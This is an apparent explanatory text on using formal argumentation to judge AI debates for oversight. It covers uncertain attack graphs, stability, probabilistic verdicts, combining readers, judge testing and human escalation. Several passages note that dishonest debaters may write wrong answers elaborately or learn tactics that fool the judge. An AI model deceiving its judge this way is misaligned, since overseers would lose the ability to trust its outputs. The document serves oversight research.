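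In the version of the patch debate with f, suppose the analyst doubts c's attack on b and both attacks between d and e. These three doubts give eight completions, and the grounded rule rejects a in all of them, so the overseer can leave the doubts unresolved. If the analyst also doubts d's attack on c, a becomes possibly accepted, and the overseer should check that attack before acting.

*A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Mailly, 2020) adds a third kind of doubt, in which two arguments are known to conflict but the direction of the attack is unclear. This fits the email and the review log in the original debate. The attack could run from d to e, from e to d, or both ways, and each possibility gives a different verdict on a. Marking the two attacks as separately uncertain would add a fourth completion that nobody believes, in which the records don't conflict at all.

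Checking whether an argument is accepted in every completion is coNP-complete under the grounded rule and even harder under the preferred rule. Allowing the direction of some arrows to be uncertain doesn't raise the worst-case difficulty. But with ten doubtful arrows, a computer can try all 1,024 graphs.

### Evidence that has not arrived yet

A graph that correctly records the debate so far can still change when new evidence arrives. Mailly and Rossit (2020), in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*, call a graph *stable* with respect to an argument if no possible addition would change whether the rule accepts that argument. They assume a known, finite list of arguments that could still appear. These become uncertain arguments in an incomplete framework, so the same methods apply.

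Suppose B has just made argument f, and the overseer can think of two pieces of evidence that might still turn up. Evidence that the log server uses a different time zone (m) would undercut f and leave argument a undecided. Evidence that the team has added tests covering the login module (j) would defeat b and get argument a accepted. Either would change the verdict on argument a, so its rejection is not stable. If the overseer checks the tests and finds that nobody has added any, only m remains. Argument a may then move from rejected to undecided, but it can't become accepted.

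Mailly and Rossit would now call the graph stable, because they distinguish only between accepted and not accepted. Other definitions count a move from rejected to undecided as a change. Mailly and Rossit's definition is the useful one for a company that deploys a patch only when someone has shown it to be safe, since the company waits whether the verdict is rejected or undecided.

The Dutch police use stability to decide when to stop asking questions. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024) describes their system for online fraud complaints. A citizen describes what happened, and the system extracts facts such as whether the person paid and whether the goods arrived. The citizen corrects any mistakes, and the system builds arguments from 43 handwritten rules. If one of the 15 facts it can ask about could still change its advice, it asks another question. Otherwise it stops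 and advises the citizen whether to file a complaint.

Those 15 facts allow 5,443,200 different states of knowledge, and checking for stability is coNP-complete in general. The police therefore use the approximation developed in *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, 2022). Any case it reports as stable is stable, but it can miss some stable cases, and the system then asks the citizen an unnecessary question. A check takes 1.7 milliseconds on average. People have used the system more than 300,000 times since September 2019, and its advice agrees with the decisions of human analysts in about 85% of submitted complaints. Some of the disagreement is because the analysts decide later, when they know more.

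This is good evidence that the method works when the relevant facts are known in advance. Fraud has a legal definition, and the police worked with prosecutors to write the rules. In an AI debate, however, the debaters can raise anything, so an overseer's list of possible additions will be incomplete, and a "stable" verdict will be stable only against the objections she thought of.

### Putting a probability on the verdict

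If the analyst can estimate the probability *p* of each doubtful item, the overseer can calculate how likely each verdict is. In the *constellation* approach to probabilistic argumentation, every possible graph gets a probability. If the items are independent, the graph's probability is the product of *p* for each item it contains and 1 − *p* for each item it could have contained but doesn't. The probability that an argument is accepted is the total probability of the graphs in which the rule accepts it.

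With every argument certain and every attack at 0.9, the two versions of the patch debate give:

| | a accepted | a undecided | a rejected | All attacks present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without f (five attacks) | 24.7% | 59.0% | 16.3% | 59.0% |
| With f (six attacks) | 18.8% | 5.9% | 75.3% | 53.1% |

The larger graph is more likely to contain an error, but its verdict is more likely to be right, because several of its arrows don't affect a. The overseer should therefore worry more about the few arrows her decision depends on than about the accuracy of the whole graph.

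Popescu and Wallner (2024), in *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach*, show how hard the exact calculation can be. It requires counting graphs, which is usually much harder than finding one. Computing the probability that an argument is accepted is #P-complete even when no arguments attack each other in a circle. Their prototype solves a related problem, the probability that a given set is a complete extension, on graphs of up to 750 arguments, depending on how the attacks are arranged. An overseer can usually settle for an estimate. If she draws 10,000 graphs at random and applies the grounded rule to each, the share in which the argument is accepted will normally be within one percentage point of the exact probability.

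The probabilities are the weak point, because measured recall is an average and some attacks, such as c's on b, are harder to find than others. Errors also tend to occur together. A reader who misunderstands the email will probably miss both of d's arrows, so it is wrong to treat the two misses as independent. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) studies frameworks that attach the uncertainty to premises or rules, so that one doubtful premise affects every argument built on it. This seems closer to how evidence fails, but it requires a graph that records the premises.

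### Combining several readers

Readers who agree on the graph can still reach different conclusions. In the original patch debate, one may believe the log and accept {a, c, e}, another may believe the email and accept {b, d}, and a third may leave everything undecided. Each of these positions is coherent, but a majority vote on each argument can produce an incoherent result. Suppose three records each name a different person as the only reviewer, so each record attacks the other two and all three attack b. If three readers each believe a different record, the vote rejects all three records and also rejects b, even though it has rejected every argument against b.

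Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2017), in *Pareto Optimality and Strategy-Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation*, studied three methods that avoid such results:

- The *sceptical* method starts by accepting or rejecting an argument only if every reader did.
- The *credulous* method starts by accepting an argument if at least one reader accepted it and none rejected it, and by rejecting one in the corresponding case.
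- The *super credulous* method starts from the credulous result and adds whatever follows from it.

The first two then change to undecided any label that the remaining labels don't justify.

Under the credulous method, a reader who wants the group's result to be close to their own opinion can gain by misreporting that opinion. Suppose that in the patch debate one reader believes the log and the other thinks nothing is settled. If both report honestly, the group accepts a, because nobody rejects it. If the second reader pretends to believe the email, the two reports conflict on every argument and the group leaves everything undecided. That result matches the second reader's real opinion exactly and moves the group away from the first reader's.

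The sceptical method is more robust but not strategy-proof in general. In the earlier example, one record names Lee as the only reviewer and the other names Ortiz. If two readers each believe a different record, both accept a, but the group can't accept either record, so it can't reject b or accept a. If the reader who trusts the Lee record pretends to trust the Ortiz record, the group accepts a. That reader then disagrees with the group about two arguments instead of four, and the other reader agrees with the group about all four.

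Awad and colleagues considered four ways of measuring how close a result is to a reader's opinion. The sceptical method is strategy-proof under one of them. Under that measure, "undecided" lies between accepting and rejecting, and a reader won't accept a worse result on one argument in return for a better result on another. Under the other three, some readers can gain by misreporting their opinions, but doing so never harms another reader. With the credulous and super credulous methods, misreporting can harm other readers under all four measures.

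What is harmless to the readers can still harm the overseer. In the last example, she sees two readers agreeing about who reviewed the code when they actually disagree. She would do better to collect the evaluations separately, give readers no stake in the group's result, and use the sceptical method. That method will leave more cases undecided, but a disagreement between readers is a reason to look more closely.

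### A test on known answers

All these checks start from a graph and a rule, and none of them shows how often the resulting verdicts are true. For that, an overseer needs a test:

1. Collect questions with answers that someone can verify but that the judge can't easily work out alone. Use one group to choose prompts and thresholds, and keep the rest for the test.
2. Toss a coin to decide which model argues for the true answer.
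3. Hold each debate twice, with the speaking order swapped.
4. Give the same transcripts to a direct judge, and ask a judge who has seen no debate as well.
5. Record each verdict as right, wrong or undecided, and compare methods only on the same debates.

Order affects the verdicts of both direct judges and formal rules. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, people chose the side using a rhetorical device 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. The grounded rule is more likely to favour whoever speaks last. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a fast decision model on 1,850 pairs of responses, presenting each pair in both orders. The model changed its choice on 95 pairs, and was at least 90% confident on only three of those.

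How good a formal method looks can depend on the direct judge it is compared with. The gradual method of Han and colleagues beat a language model by 4.0 percentage points, but by only 2.8 when the model reasoned step by step. The overseer should compare the formal method with the best direct judge she could use. Jiang and colleagues also included a judge with no help from the debaters, which shows whether the debate was worth holding.

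Accuracy alone can hide a judge's preference for one debater. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) measures how much a model gains by telling the truth instead of lying. If the judge believes the model with probability 0.8 when it is truthful and 0.6 when it lies, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. This score is positive even though the judge believes the model's lies 60% of the time.

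### A gain that is only selection

Suppose an overseer runs this test on 100 questions, which gives 200 debates. The formal method reaches a verdict in 120 of them and gets 90 right. Direct judgement reaches a verdict in all 200 and gets 140 right. As a share of the verdicts reached, that is 75% correct for the formal method and 70% for direct judgement, so the formal method appears to be five points better.

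| Debates | Formal method | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 120 that the formal method decided | 90 right (75%) | 93 right (77.5%) |
| 80 that it left undecided | no verdict | 47 right (58.8%) |
| All 200 | 90 right, 30 wrong, 80 undecided | 140 right (70%) |

Direct judgement was slightly better on the debates that both methods decided. The formal method's apparent advantage came from leaving out the hard cases. Using the formal method where it gives a verdict and direct judgement elsewhere would get 137 debates right, three fewer than direct judgement alone. That difference is too small to show which method is better. If the two disagreed on 21 of the 120 debates, for instance, direct judgement would have been right on 12 and the formal method on nine, which could easily be chance.

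The undecided cases may still be useful. Direct judgement was right far less often on them, so the graph did identify debates that needed a second look. But the direct judge might identify them just as well without the graph. To test this, the overseer should let the judge abstain on the 80 debates where it is least confident and see whether it gets more than 93 of the other 120 right.

She also needs to know what share of future accepted verdicts is likely to be wrong. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let a judge abstain when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which they set using questions with known answers. They count the errors among accepted verdicts and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. For the 30 errors in 120 here, the limit is about 32% with 95% confidence. To show that no more than 10% of accepted verdicts are wrong, she would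 need at least 29 test cases with no errors, or 46 with one. These figures assume independent test cases, so two debates on the same question shouldn't count as two cases.

A judge's confidence in its verdict can't replace checking the verdict. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports results for a baseline that used GPT-4's confidence without adjusting it and aimed for at least 85% agreement with people. The baseline missed that target in every run on two of the four datasets.

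Even a carefully chosen threshold is reliable only while new cases resemble the test cases. New cases may differ because the overseer most needs help with questions that nobody can verify, and because debaters trained against the judge may learn tactics that the test debates didn't contain.

### When to involve a person

Some verdicts deserve closer human review before anyone acts on them:

- Adding or removing one plausible arrow, or changing one close score, would change the decision.
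- The main claim is undecided, or its status depends on two records that contradict each other.
- Readers drew different graphs, or evaluated the same graph differently.
- The formal verdict and the direct verdict disagree.
- Swapping the speaking order changes the winner.
- The decision depends on an argument from the last round that nobody has answered or questioned.
- The winning case has more necessary steps than anyone has checked.
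- The question is unlike those in the test, or the decision would be hard to reverse.

The reviewer should first check the arrow or fact that the decision depends on, outside the debate if possible. Odekerken warns that analysts may give a system too much responsibility and stop noticing its mistakes. She therefore proposes that a system for classifying suspicious web shops show the analyst both the reasons for its advice and the further facts that would change it. A debate judge could similarly report that the patch should wait unless the log's clock turns out to be wrong.

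A confident verdict with none of these warning signs can still be false. Li and colleagues found that their model's confidence was less useful for spotting errors when the wrong answer was written more elaborately, and a dishonest debater has a strong incentive to write that way. The overseer should therefore also send a random sample of the apparently safe verdicts for review, to find errors that the warning signs miss.
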